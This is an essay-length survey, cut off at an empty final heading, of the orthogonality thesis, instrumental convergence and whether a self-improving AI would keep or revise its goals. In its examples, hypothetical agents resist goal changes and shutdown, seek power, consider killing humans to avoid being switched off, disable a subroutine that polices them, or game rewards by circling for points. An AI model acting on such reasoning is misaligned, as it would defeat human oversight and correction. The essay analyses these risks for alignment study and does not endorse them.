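# The orthogonality thesis and self-improvement: whether an agent's power to improve itself can be independent of its values

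## The thesis and the terms it depends on

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence is independent of what it ultimately wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual form: an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist, and an agent's position on one axis doesn't indicate its position on the other.

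An agent that can rewrite its own program chooses what to change based on its goals, and those choices partly determine its later intelligence. Its goals might therefore affect how intelligent it becomes, even if they put no limit on how intelligent it could be at the start.

The best-known illustration of the thesis is older than its name. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in practically every field, whose makers had mistakenly given it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It does this without malice or any error in reasoning. The story illustrates what the thesis permits, but it isn't evidence about what anyone is likely to build. Bostrom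 later added machines that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, or calculating more digits of pi. He thinks such goals seem too silly for a clever mind because people judge by human minds, which form a small cluster among all possible minds. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, for example, seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical in structure.

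Much of the interest in the thesis comes from the alignment problem, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes roughly as the problem of making sure artificial agents want what people want them to want. If intelligence brought good goals with it, alignment would need much less deliberate work, because developers could concentrate on capability and expect decent aims to follow. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, sees the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that they cannot count on this. The warning is limited, because Bostrom's claim is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He adds in a footnote that a possible combination may be hard to build, though he suspects that a machine devoted to the digits of pi would be easier to make than one with humane values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026)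 disputes the claim and calls scenarios that rest on an absolute separation of intelligence and values highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

### Intelligence, beliefs and goals

The thesis depends heavily on what counts as intelligence. Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Armstrong, who thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, means an agent's ability to achieve its goals across varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. Neither definition includes wisdom or moral sense, and Bostrom leaves them out on purpose. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on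 a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on some other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he points out that the man might still plan superbly, and that this kind of skill is what matters to anyone trying to work out what a powerful system will do. His narrow definition leaves open what a fully rational agent would want, if full rationality takes more than instrumental skill.

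Philosophers often use the term instrumental rationality more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person displays it in so far as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and on one reading the means need only be suitable given what she believes. Suppose she wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that she thinks contains gin but actually contains petrol. Her intention fits her desires and beliefs, so she is coherent in this sense, even though she ends up with a glass of petrol. Bostrom's definition is more demanding because it includes skill at prediction, and someone with that skill would not often make such mistakes. It therefore includes a good deal of epistemic rationality, which means forming and revising beliefs so that they fit the evidence and tend to be true. *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* illustrates a failure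 of epistemic rationality with a person who wrongly believes that a room contains a bookcase, walks over to fetch a book and is disappointed. Bostrom's definition thus requires an intelligent agent to have largely accurate beliefs about whatever its plans involve, but it doesn't settle whether the agent must also care about accuracy, or in what way.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as the machine in the story wants paperclips. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which most people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental goals depend on intelligence, since an agent has to work out which means will achieve its final goals.

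Where the theory has to be exact, a utility function takes the place of goals. This is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, took the notion over from economics to describe how advanced AI systems would choose, and his running example is a chess-playing robot. Let such a robot score a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. To assess an action *a*, it takes every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies its utility *u* by its probability, and adds up the results:

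EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The sum is the expected utility of the action. A bold attack that wins six times in ten and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, and a line that is sure to draw has an expected utility of 0.5, so the robot attacks. If a draw scores 0.7 instead, the robot plays for the draw, even though its knowledge of chess is the same.

Tarsney notes that this way of choosing is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. That fits the orthogonality thesis but gives it little support, because classical decision theory assumes that the variables for knowledge and value are independent, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, makes a similar concession. He says the thesis would be trivially true for an AI with a separate utility function that its designers could swap for another, but many possible agents, including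 neural networks and humans, have no separate utility function.

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own program, parameters, inputs or goals, for better or worse. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in versatile ways can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its source code. One of their worries is that the agent will replace its goals with easier ones. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the agent more capable. Omohundro's robot improves itself if it finds a more efficient algorithm for choosing moves. If it only raises the number in a register that records its wins, it has modified itself without playing any better.

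Some working systems already do both. In the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), coding agents edit their own source code based on a comparison of how several agents did on the same task. Earlier systems used one agent's attempt at a time. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, leads 26% of the company's research and development on new models. Anthropic means by this that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Wen's survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The studies in the survey do not yet establish self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

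### Hume on reason and desire

The thesis has a precursor in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the "slave of the passions". By passions he meant emotions, feelings and desires. Hume thought that reason guides action by discovering facts and causes and effects, but that the impulse to act has to come from a passion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* distinguishes three arguments for this view. The first appeals largely to experience. A person may learn by reasoning that A causes B, but this will not move her if she is indifferent to both. If she wants or dreads B, she comes to want or dread A as well, and she acts. In the second argument, Hume infers from this that reason cannot restrain a desire either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one by itself. He thinks that when people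 describe reason as restraining passion, they are often mistaking a calm passion for reason. The third argument does not rest on experience. A belief can misrepresent what it is about, but a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot contradict the truth. This is why Hume notoriously remarks that someone who would let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch does nothing contrary to reason.

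One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know what is good, and that knowing it would make the agent want it. Hume's theory that beliefs alone never motivate would block the second step. But the theory is disputed. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* lists among its opponents the "besire" theorists, whose name combines "belief" and "desire". Bostrom can draw on Hume's theory, but his thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring those beliefs. It might also be built so differently from humans that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires, while it still pursues whatever goal its makers chose.

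It is easy to accept that other desires could override an agent's motivating beliefs, since people often act against their better judgement. It is harder to accept that a superintelligence might lack those beliefs, because an excellent reasoner would presumably be good at finding moral truths, if there are any. Bostrom answers that fully grasping moral facts might require some faculty beyond instrumental rationality.

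### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same means. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that makes paperclips will both fail if someone destroys them, so both have a reason to survive, even if neither values survival itself. Bostrom's list of convergent goals also includes keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Cognitive enhancement bears most directly on self-improvement. An agent that doesn't value intelligence for its own sake may still want more of it, because it will then make more paperclips. Omohundro stresses that learning faster or running a better algorithm improves a system's performance for the whole of its future.

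Tarsney has tried to make the general idea precise by considering a rational agent whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if this agent is more likely than not to pursue it. On this approach, he finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, which other philosophers have recently doubted. But he also shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. Convergence is therefore a tendency with exceptions. Bostrom himself allows that an agent may prefer less knowledge or intelligence when the disadvantages of having more outweigh the benefits to it.

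### Bostrom's caveats

Bostrom mentions three constraints, which he calls weak, on which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. First, a very unintelligent system may have too little memory to hold a complex goal. Second, a goal may not count as an agent's own until it is integrated with the agent's decision-making, which also takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, storing a declaration of human rights in a thermostat's memory would not make the thermostat care about human rights. Third, among minds that can modify themselves, an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for very long".

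The limits on memory and processing prevent simple agents from having complex goals. They don't rule out the paperclip maximiser, which combines a powerful mind with a simple goal. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, objects that the memory constraint is not weak, because innumerable purposes are beyond any given agent's capacity. That is true, but innumerable others may remain within it, and the number of purposes excluded is no evidence that intelligence favours good goals over bad ones.

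The mind that wants to be stupid is a different case, because it is intelligent enough for its goal but pursuing the goal removes its intelligence. Armstrong is blunter than Bostrom about such cases and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His examples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and one that wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He adds that it is hard to see how an agent that wants to be less efficient could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and claims only that the remaining combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. He expressly declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. This preserves the thesis as a claim about what an agent can be like at a given moment, but leaves out how agents change. A self-modifying agent moves on Bostrom's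 graph, and the mind that wants to be stupid moves down the intelligence axis because of its goal. With his caveat about this mind, Bostrom therefore already concedes some link between an agent's goals and its power to improve itself, though he does not say how common the link is.

Cannon thinks it is very common. Any purpose that undermines itself, directly or indirectly, will prevent its agent from carrying on as it is, and there are innumerable purposes of this kind too. He is right that a goal need not be about intelligence to destroy it. For example, an agent that wants to give away all its computing hardware will lose its intelligence. But self-undermining goals are a special group, and the paperclip maximiser's goal does not appear to be one of them, since more intelligence would help it make more paperclips.

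### Three conditions for self-improvement

An agent that raises its own intelligence and pursues the same final goal throughout has to meet three conditions:

1. It must want to improve, whether as an end or as a means.
2. It must judge correctly which changes are improvements.
3. It must keep its final goal while it improves.

The chess robot can fall short of each. If it has no interest in playing better, it will leave its program alone. If it wants to play better but judges badly, it may install a worse algorithm, believing it to be better, and any damage to its judgement will affect how it assesses the next change. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail before they alter anything. The robot might also improve its play but change its aim through a subtle mistake, and it would then spend its whole future working capably at something the original robot did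 not want. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a rational agent would not do this on purpose, since an agent that wants X makes X less likely by turning itself into one that wants Y, but his argument does not cover accidental changes.

Values could matter under any of the three headings. Some goals may give an agent no reason to improve itself. An agent also needs a standard to tell better reasoning from worse, and it may have to care about truth, at least as a means, to apply that standard honestly. Some goals may not survive a change in how the agent understands the world. If nearly every goal met all three conditions, the independence of intelligence and goals would extend to the power of self-improvement. If a large class of goals failed one of them, an agent with such a goal might still be highly intelligent, but only if someone else made it so.

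## The versions of the thesis and the arguments for them

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis often have different claims in mind. One is that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. A second is that an unusual goal makes an agent no harder to design or run. A third is that people are likely to build such agents, and a fourth is that the agents would keep their goals while they improved themselves. Bostrom's wording commits him only to the first claim, and most of the arguments for the thesis support little more than that.

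### Four claims

Weak orthogonality is the claim that, for each tractable goal, some possible agent design combines that goal with high intelligence, even if other designs can't. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets the limit to tractable goals in *Orthogonality Thesis*, meaning goals that someone could work out how to pursue. This excludes, for example, wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, which no agent could achieve, however intelligent it was. To refute weak orthogonality, a critic would have to name a tractable goal of manageable complexity that isn't about the agent's own intelligence, and show that no highly intelligent agent could have it. This would be hard to show because it would have to hold for every possible design.

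Strong orthogonality adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal". A paperclip maximiser would need no blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and it would be as capable as an agent with the same resources and a nobler aim. Yudkowsky says the claim is false if wanting paperclips requires blind spots that limit an agent's intelligence, or if agents with most goals have special trouble working out how to keep pursuing them or designing successors that will. He includes these difficulties because he means the claim to be true in practice, not merely by definition. Strong orthogonality therefore already covers part of self-improvement.

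Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis, reads the strong form as a claim about program length:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

Each length is that of the shortest program that does the job, and the constant allows for the code that joins the parts. Suppose a general planner takes ten million characters, a definition of paperclips two thousand, and the joining code five hundred. Strong orthogonality then implies that a paperclip maximiser with the planner's full ability can be written in about 10,002,500 characters. If the shortest one took twelve million, combining the planner with this goal would require about two million extra characters, and strong orthogonality would be false. It would also be false if some long and complex goals added almost no code because they reused parts of the planner, since intelligence would then go more naturally with those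 goals than with others. Taylor rejects the strong form, partly because an agent's goals may change as its concepts do.

Length is only one kind of difficulty, because a short program can be hopelessly slow. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the issue of efficiency in the comments on *Orthogonality Thesis*, a version of Yudkowsky's article on the online encyclopedia Arbital. Yudkowsky suggested calling the thesis true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient at thinking as any other agent with equivalent resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, which requires the efficiency gap to shrink to nothing as systems become more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even if 50% efficiency was enough. For example, a large mind might need constant effort to stop processes inside it from spreading for their own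 sake, and a mind that let its character drift could save that effort. He also thought that human values were more likely than a goal of making paperclips to reduce an agent's efficiency, so a failure of the thesis would probably be bad news.

A small handicap need not matter much. Christiano imagined two competing projects, each varying randomly in productivity, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still have about a 48% chance of being the more productive. But the handicap matters more over a longer period, because the random variation averages out, and self-improvement may well take many steps.

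Yudkowsky says the thesis has no bearing on whether anyone will build such agents. That depends on what developers want and what their methods produce. Evidence that nearly all feasible methods lead to the same few goals would refute the claim that agents with arbitrary goals are likely. In an early draft of his paper, Armstrong treated this claim as a statement of ignorance. As far as anyone could then tell, people who could build a superintelligence could build one with more or less any goal. He expected the range to narrow as people learned how AI would work in practice. He wrote that by the time the first such systems were about to be built, the thesis would "likely have pretty much collapsed" into a prediction of particular goals, either those the designers wanted or specific mistakes.

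The stability claim is that an agent can repeatedly raise its intelligence and keep its final goal. It would be false if self-improvement reliably changed certain goals, even in agents that saw the danger and tried to prevent it. An agent could be possible, easy to specify and popular with developers, and still lose its goal after a few rounds of improvement. If this happened with some goals and not others, strong orthogonality would also be false, since Yudkowsky takes it to rule out special difficulty in keeping a particular goal.

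### Possible minds and general planners

The simplest argument for weak orthogonality appeals to the number of possible minds. Yudkowsky points out that there are two to the power of a million minds that take a million bits to describe, so the claim that none of them has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong. Like Bostrom's remark about the small cluster of human minds, this is a useful corrective, but it isn't specific to goals. The same reasoning would suggest that some brilliant minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky raises this objection and accepts that, for a sceptic, the argument supports at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. A commenter on Arbital compares it to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers.

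Yudkowsky thinks that goals differ from sums in one important way. Theorists can write down designs for agents that would be effective and that accept any utility function as an input. Nobody has a comparable design that accepts any answer to 2 + 2. Behind this reply is a better argument, about planning:

1. To plan, an agent predicts what would follow from each course of action and searches for one whose results score well.
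2. What would follow from an action is a matter of fact, whatever the agent wants.
3. The machinery for predicting and searching would therefore work just as well with another way of scoring results.

If a highly intelligent planner can exist at all, then, it can exist with almost any tractable goal.

The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that learns to maximise its reward. Armstrong's draft claimed that AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI can maximise only functions of what it senses, such as a reward signal, because its model of the world has no fixed vocabulary in which to define a paperclip. In the published paper, Armstrong refers to reward signals instead. The difference matters because an agent that wants the signal for paperclips might be just as satisfied with the signal and no paperclips. Strictly,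 AIXI shows that an agent with unlimited intelligence can pursue any reward, which is a narrower claim than that it can pursue any goal.

Armstrong also has a more practical version. Suppose someone builds an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the likely consequences of decisions, and connects it to an AI of human ability that has goal *G*. The AI asks the Oracle about its options and takes the one that best achieves *G*, so together they form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis would therefore have to deny that Oracles are possible. But an AI of human ability might never think to ask about the best plans, so the Oracle would have to propose plans as well as assess them. It would then be a planner that accepts any goal, and the dispute is about whether such a planner can exist.

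The second premise is also more complicated for limited agents. An agent with unlimited computing power can predict everything, but a limited one has to decide which experiments to run and which questions to think about. Yudkowsky concedes that this choice seems to need some ordering of what matters. He answers with instrumental convergence, arguing that a paperclip maximiser needs no curiosity to study electromagnetism, provided it can see as well as people can that the knowledge will lead to more paperclips. That may be right, but it is an extra premise, and it assumes the agent is already good at foreseeing what will be useful. Christiano thought that the only robust argument for the thesis was the one about unlimited agents, which leaves open how efficient a limited agent could be.

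### Working for nothing

In his best-known argument, Yudkowsky supposes that aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would remember to harvest and eat food, and they could be strategic about everything else that affected the number of paperclips. To do this, they would need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot. These are factual questions, and their answers are the same whether or not the aliens pay. There could therefore be an agent that acts on the answers simply because it wants paperclips, and it could be at least as good at making them as those people.

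The thesis's current defence is *Orthogonality*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025 on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their book about superintelligence. It restates the argument with tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips. They argue that for every mind that could work out how to make lots of cubes in return for a large enough payment, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations directly control its actions. In their example, a person who desperately needs to sell cubes to feed a family would not give up after realising that cubes are boring, unless something else would also feed the family. An agent whose actions depend only on what leads to the most cubes would not give up either, because no judgement about what is fun or meaningful controls what it does. It could get top marks in an ethics exam and go on making cubes. Their conclusion,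 that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it as a means, is a little more cautious than the original strong form.

The doubtful step is from a mind that is paid to pursue a goal to one that pursues it unpaid. The person with a family has many other wants, perhaps including curiosity and a dislike of being wrong, and these could be part of what makes the person competent. The argument assumes that the competence would remain without them. It probably would if these wants matter only as means, because a good planner would see that checking its facts is useful, but the example doesn't settle whether that is the only way they matter.

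One commenter on Arbital complained that the argument seems to compare how hard different goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold. This objection is particularly relevant to self-improvement. As long as the cube seller wants to feed their family and is paid for cubes, they will keep supplying them, without having to keep wanting cubes through years of changes to their own mind.

Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, argues that a rational agent would not choose to change what it wants. His example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. The same commenter pointed out that this explains why an agent would try to keep its goal, but does not show that the agent could become arbitrarily powerful while keeping it.

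### What a denial would involve

Armstrong argues for the thesis by working out what someone who denies it has to believe. They must hold that there is some goal *G* that no efficient agent in the real world could have. It follows that a being with unlimited intelligence and resources that wanted *G* could not design an efficient agent with that goal, and neither could a human society given a million years. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Armstrong also counts an organised society as a kind of agent, so a wealthy society that badly wanted to achieve *G* could not do so. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

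The list is an effective challenge because it puts the burden on critics to say which goal they have in mind. But it adds no independent evidence, since, as Armstrong says, the later items mostly follow from the first and illustrate how strong it is. The society example has the same weakness as the cube seller, because a society might pursue *G* in response to a threat or a reward and keep all its other goals.

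Armstrong deliberately uses threats elsewhere in the paper. People with a gun to their head may put all their skill into what the gunman wants, and they are no less intelligent than before. A designer could build both parties into one AI, with a simple subroutine that measures progress towards *G* and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there is too little. The whole system would then be an intelligent agent that pursues *G*. This supports weak orthogonality but not the strong form, because it is the sort of twisted design that Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximiser doesn't need. It would also be a bad candidate for self-improvement, because the threatened part would have every reason to disable the subroutine as soon as it was clever enough.

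Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false for superintelligences that people could actually build. Under convergence, all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under incompleteness, they could have many different goals, but large categories of goals would be out of reach. His argument against convergence is that designers with goal *G* would do all they could to keep their creation's goal from drifting, and so would a self-improving AI with goal *G*. Convergence requires nearly all of them to fail, for the vast majority of goals, even when they foresee the drift, which seems unlikely. Armstrong admits that the argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough to make the thesis false. He also accepts that his arguments don't "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they make it more probable.

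A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that self-improvement might make agents' goals converge. An agent might be unable to improve itself beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise, and this ability might also lead any agent that has it to the same goal. Armstrong considered this very unlikely and asked why philosophical ability should have such an effect if mathematical ability would not. The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to aim for are both questions about what one ought to do, and that among known minds the ability to improve on one seems to go with a tendency to reason about the other. This is weak evidence, because the known minds are mostly human. But Armstrong had no direct evidence against the suggestion either, and his general argument that agents will guard their goals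 doesn't answer it, because an agent might need philosophical ability to keep improving.

### Skill at earning any reward

Unlike these arguments, the one that the philosopher Leonard Dung makes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* depends on how developers make AI in practice. He bases it on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns it more reward. Developers choose the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the system gets. Dung observes that they can train a system to become excellent at maximising more or less any such function. He also argues that the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal, at least if having a goal just means showing certain patterns of behaviour. If both points are right, skill and goals are independent in many of the systems that people already build. Dung's examples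 include video-game systems that became very good at something pointless, collecting points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as their designers intended.

Dung acknowledges that his argument requires that the reward not be too rare, and that it may not apply to systems that learn in other ways, because it is harder to say what their final goals would be. He also leaves open the larger question of whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some could, broad intelligence would indirectly constrain goals.

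*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* argues that, on the evidence so far, an agent's power to improve itself cannot be independent of its values. Chess engines model nothing beyond the 64 squares and protein-folding models only fold proteins, which suggests that a narrow objective gives a system too little to learn from. The essay concedes that each such failure to generalise is usually weak evidence, and that language prediction has generalised further than most other objectives. Language prediction is awkward for both sides, because predicting the next word is a narrow aim that has produced the most broadly capable systems there are, but the text those systems learn from covers most of human life. A system that learned only to count paperclips would have no such material.

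Experiments with games suggest, as Dung would hope, that an unrelated reward can improve general ability, but that some rewards do it better than others. *Stratagem* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models became better at reasoning by playing simple text-based games against themselves. However, rewarding only wins may teach a model tricks that work only in the game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. *Stratagem* therefore adjusts the training signal to favour play whose reasoning would carry over to other problems, and reports strong gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

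A reward may also not be the cause of the improvement that follows it. The Qwen2.5-Math language models improved considerably on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this training led the models to retrieve answers they had already memorised. Such results are poor evidence about which rewards can create an ability, because the models had the ability, or appeared to have it, before they were rewarded. They do suggest another way the thesis could hold. If broad ability comes mainly from an earlier stage of training, developers may be able to direct the same ability towards many different goals afterwards.

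Taylor draws a less favourable conclusion in a comment on *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis*. An agent rewarded only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice, while one rewarded for exploring and finding resources is much more likely to win, even though it is no longer rewarded for winning. Dung treats such rare rewards as an exception, but Taylor thinks the problem is typical and that almost any type of agent has "especially smart values" that make it more capable than others would. Taylor grants that some type of agent may not have this problem. The example therefore doesn't count against weak orthogonality, and it counts against the strong form only if efficient agents of every type have the same problem.

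### From possible to likely

Critics often complain that defenders of the thesis argue that dangerous agents are possible and then proceed as if they had shown them to be likely. A commenter on Arbital calls the thesis "true-but-useless" in the form people defend and "useful-but-implausible" in the form they use, and worries that they may not notice the switch. The word "orthogonal" probably encourages this confusion, because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* tries to prevent it by separating two claims. The essay accepts logical orthogonality, the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds, but rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary, stupid goals would remain a plausible outcome of realistic training, self-modification and competition.

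Defenders reply that they meant only to block the assumption that intelligence brings benevolence. Armstrong opens his draft by saying that he is targeting the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, and that the paper succeeds if it makes people argue for that view instead of assuming it. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about the intuition that a superintelligence would find dull goals stupid and choose better ones. They add that this does not show how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and they base their belief that training tends to produce strange and unintended preferences on a separate argument. Tarsney likewise takes the thesis to mean only that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal.

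This is a fair account of what these authors wrote, but it means that the thesis alone is not evidence that AI will turn out badly. The account also defends only the weak form of the thesis. *Orthogonality is expensive* argued that cleanly separating an AI's goals from its intelligence takes extra resources. A commenter replied that the thesis requires only that, for any goal, some possible AI would pursue it. This is a good defense of weak orthogonality but not of strong orthogonality, which is a claim about the resources required.

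Dung also argues that an agent can understand morality without being moral, and that critics can undermine the thesis only by showing that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without certain final goals. This test is slightly too narrow for agents that change, because it leaves out abilities that would alter the goals of every agent that acquired them, as the commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested philosophical ability might. An agent would not need any particular goal to learn such an ability, but it could not keep its old goal afterwards. To apply the broader test to self-improvement, a critic has to find something that self-improvement requires, such as judging whether a new way of reasoning is better than the old one, and show that an agent cannot do it without wanting certain things for their own sake, or cannot learn it without coming to want them that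 way. The thesis survives if the agent only needs to want those things as a means to other goals.

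## Whether greater intelligence would lead an agent to better goals

An agent that sets out to improve itself has to study its own workings, and it will find its goals among them. Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a foolish goal would see that the goal is foolish and give it up. A paperclip maximiser would then stop maximising paperclips at some point in its improvement. For this to happen, the agent would have to discover that some other goal is better, and the discovery would have to move it to change. The discovery wouldn't necessarily do so, and much of the dispute is about whether it would.

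### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if the first is about general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have but more of it, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without ever questioning the goal. If so, the two premises don't form a valid argument.

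Müller and Cannon then try each sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence in both, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on moral grounds, and sometimes change them. A person whose upbringing left them devoted to counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why an intellect far beyond the human level could not do the same.

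Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine would be dangerous if its intelligence were purely instrumental. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it considers nothing outside the game. Omohundro's chess computer is dangerous because it does consider what matters outside the game, and works out that electricity, computing power and its own survival would help it to win. Müller and Cannon compare the first kind of intelligence to that of a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and the second to that of a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think as broadly as the general would not also reconsider its own goal.

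The comparison with a general who gives up a battle to win the war helps Müller and Cannon less than they suppose, because she changes an instrumental goal and keeps her final one. But their question doesn't depend on the comparison. They also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list fourteen thoughts it might have. The case for AI risk requires the system to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Apparently, the system must also never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think any line between these two sets of thoughts is arbitrary.

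### Judging a goal by the goal one already has

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies to Müller and Cannon. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since this follows from the definition of superintelligence, but he leaves open how often it would do so. His main point is that it would need a standard for comparing goals. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would still judge by the number of paperclips, so it would ask which goal would lead to more of them. In most situations it would keep its current goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill. Formal work on goal preservation starts from the same idea.

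Sometimes, though, an agent has good instrumental reasons to change its final goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the kidnapper will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser compares the outcomes and rewrites its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe other counterexamples, which they note depend on the agent's environment. Such cases don't help Müller and Cannon much, because the kidnapped maximiser changes its goal in order to get more paperclips and has learned nothing about the value of ecosystems.

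Häggström responds to the fourteen thoughts by distinguishing being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than an unintelligent agent to believe it. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a superintelligent Go player will see that keeping a promise is not better than breaking one, other things being equal. This answers most of the list, but one of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. A Go player could accept that on purely instrumental grounds, because an agent with inconsistent goals will keep undoing its own work. Some criticism of goals is therefore part of instrumental skill, but this kind of criticism would only make an agent's goals more consistent, without changing their general direction.

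Dung agrees with Häggström and considers the objection that people do revise their final goals. He suggests that the human equivalents of final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since people on hunger strike still have the drive to eat, but something else determines what they do. He also suggests that human and AI goals may have different origins. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. If he is right, their flexibility may be a sign of confusion rather than intelligence, and his argument applies best to agents with one definite final goal. An agent with several vague or conflicting goals has no single standard to refer back to, and reflection could change its goals a great deal.

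The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow view and see that, by some more fundamental measure, ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what the critics deny. The remaining dispute is whether one goal can be better than another independently of what the agent already wants, and whether an agent that understood this would be motivated by it.

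### Pain on a future Tuesday

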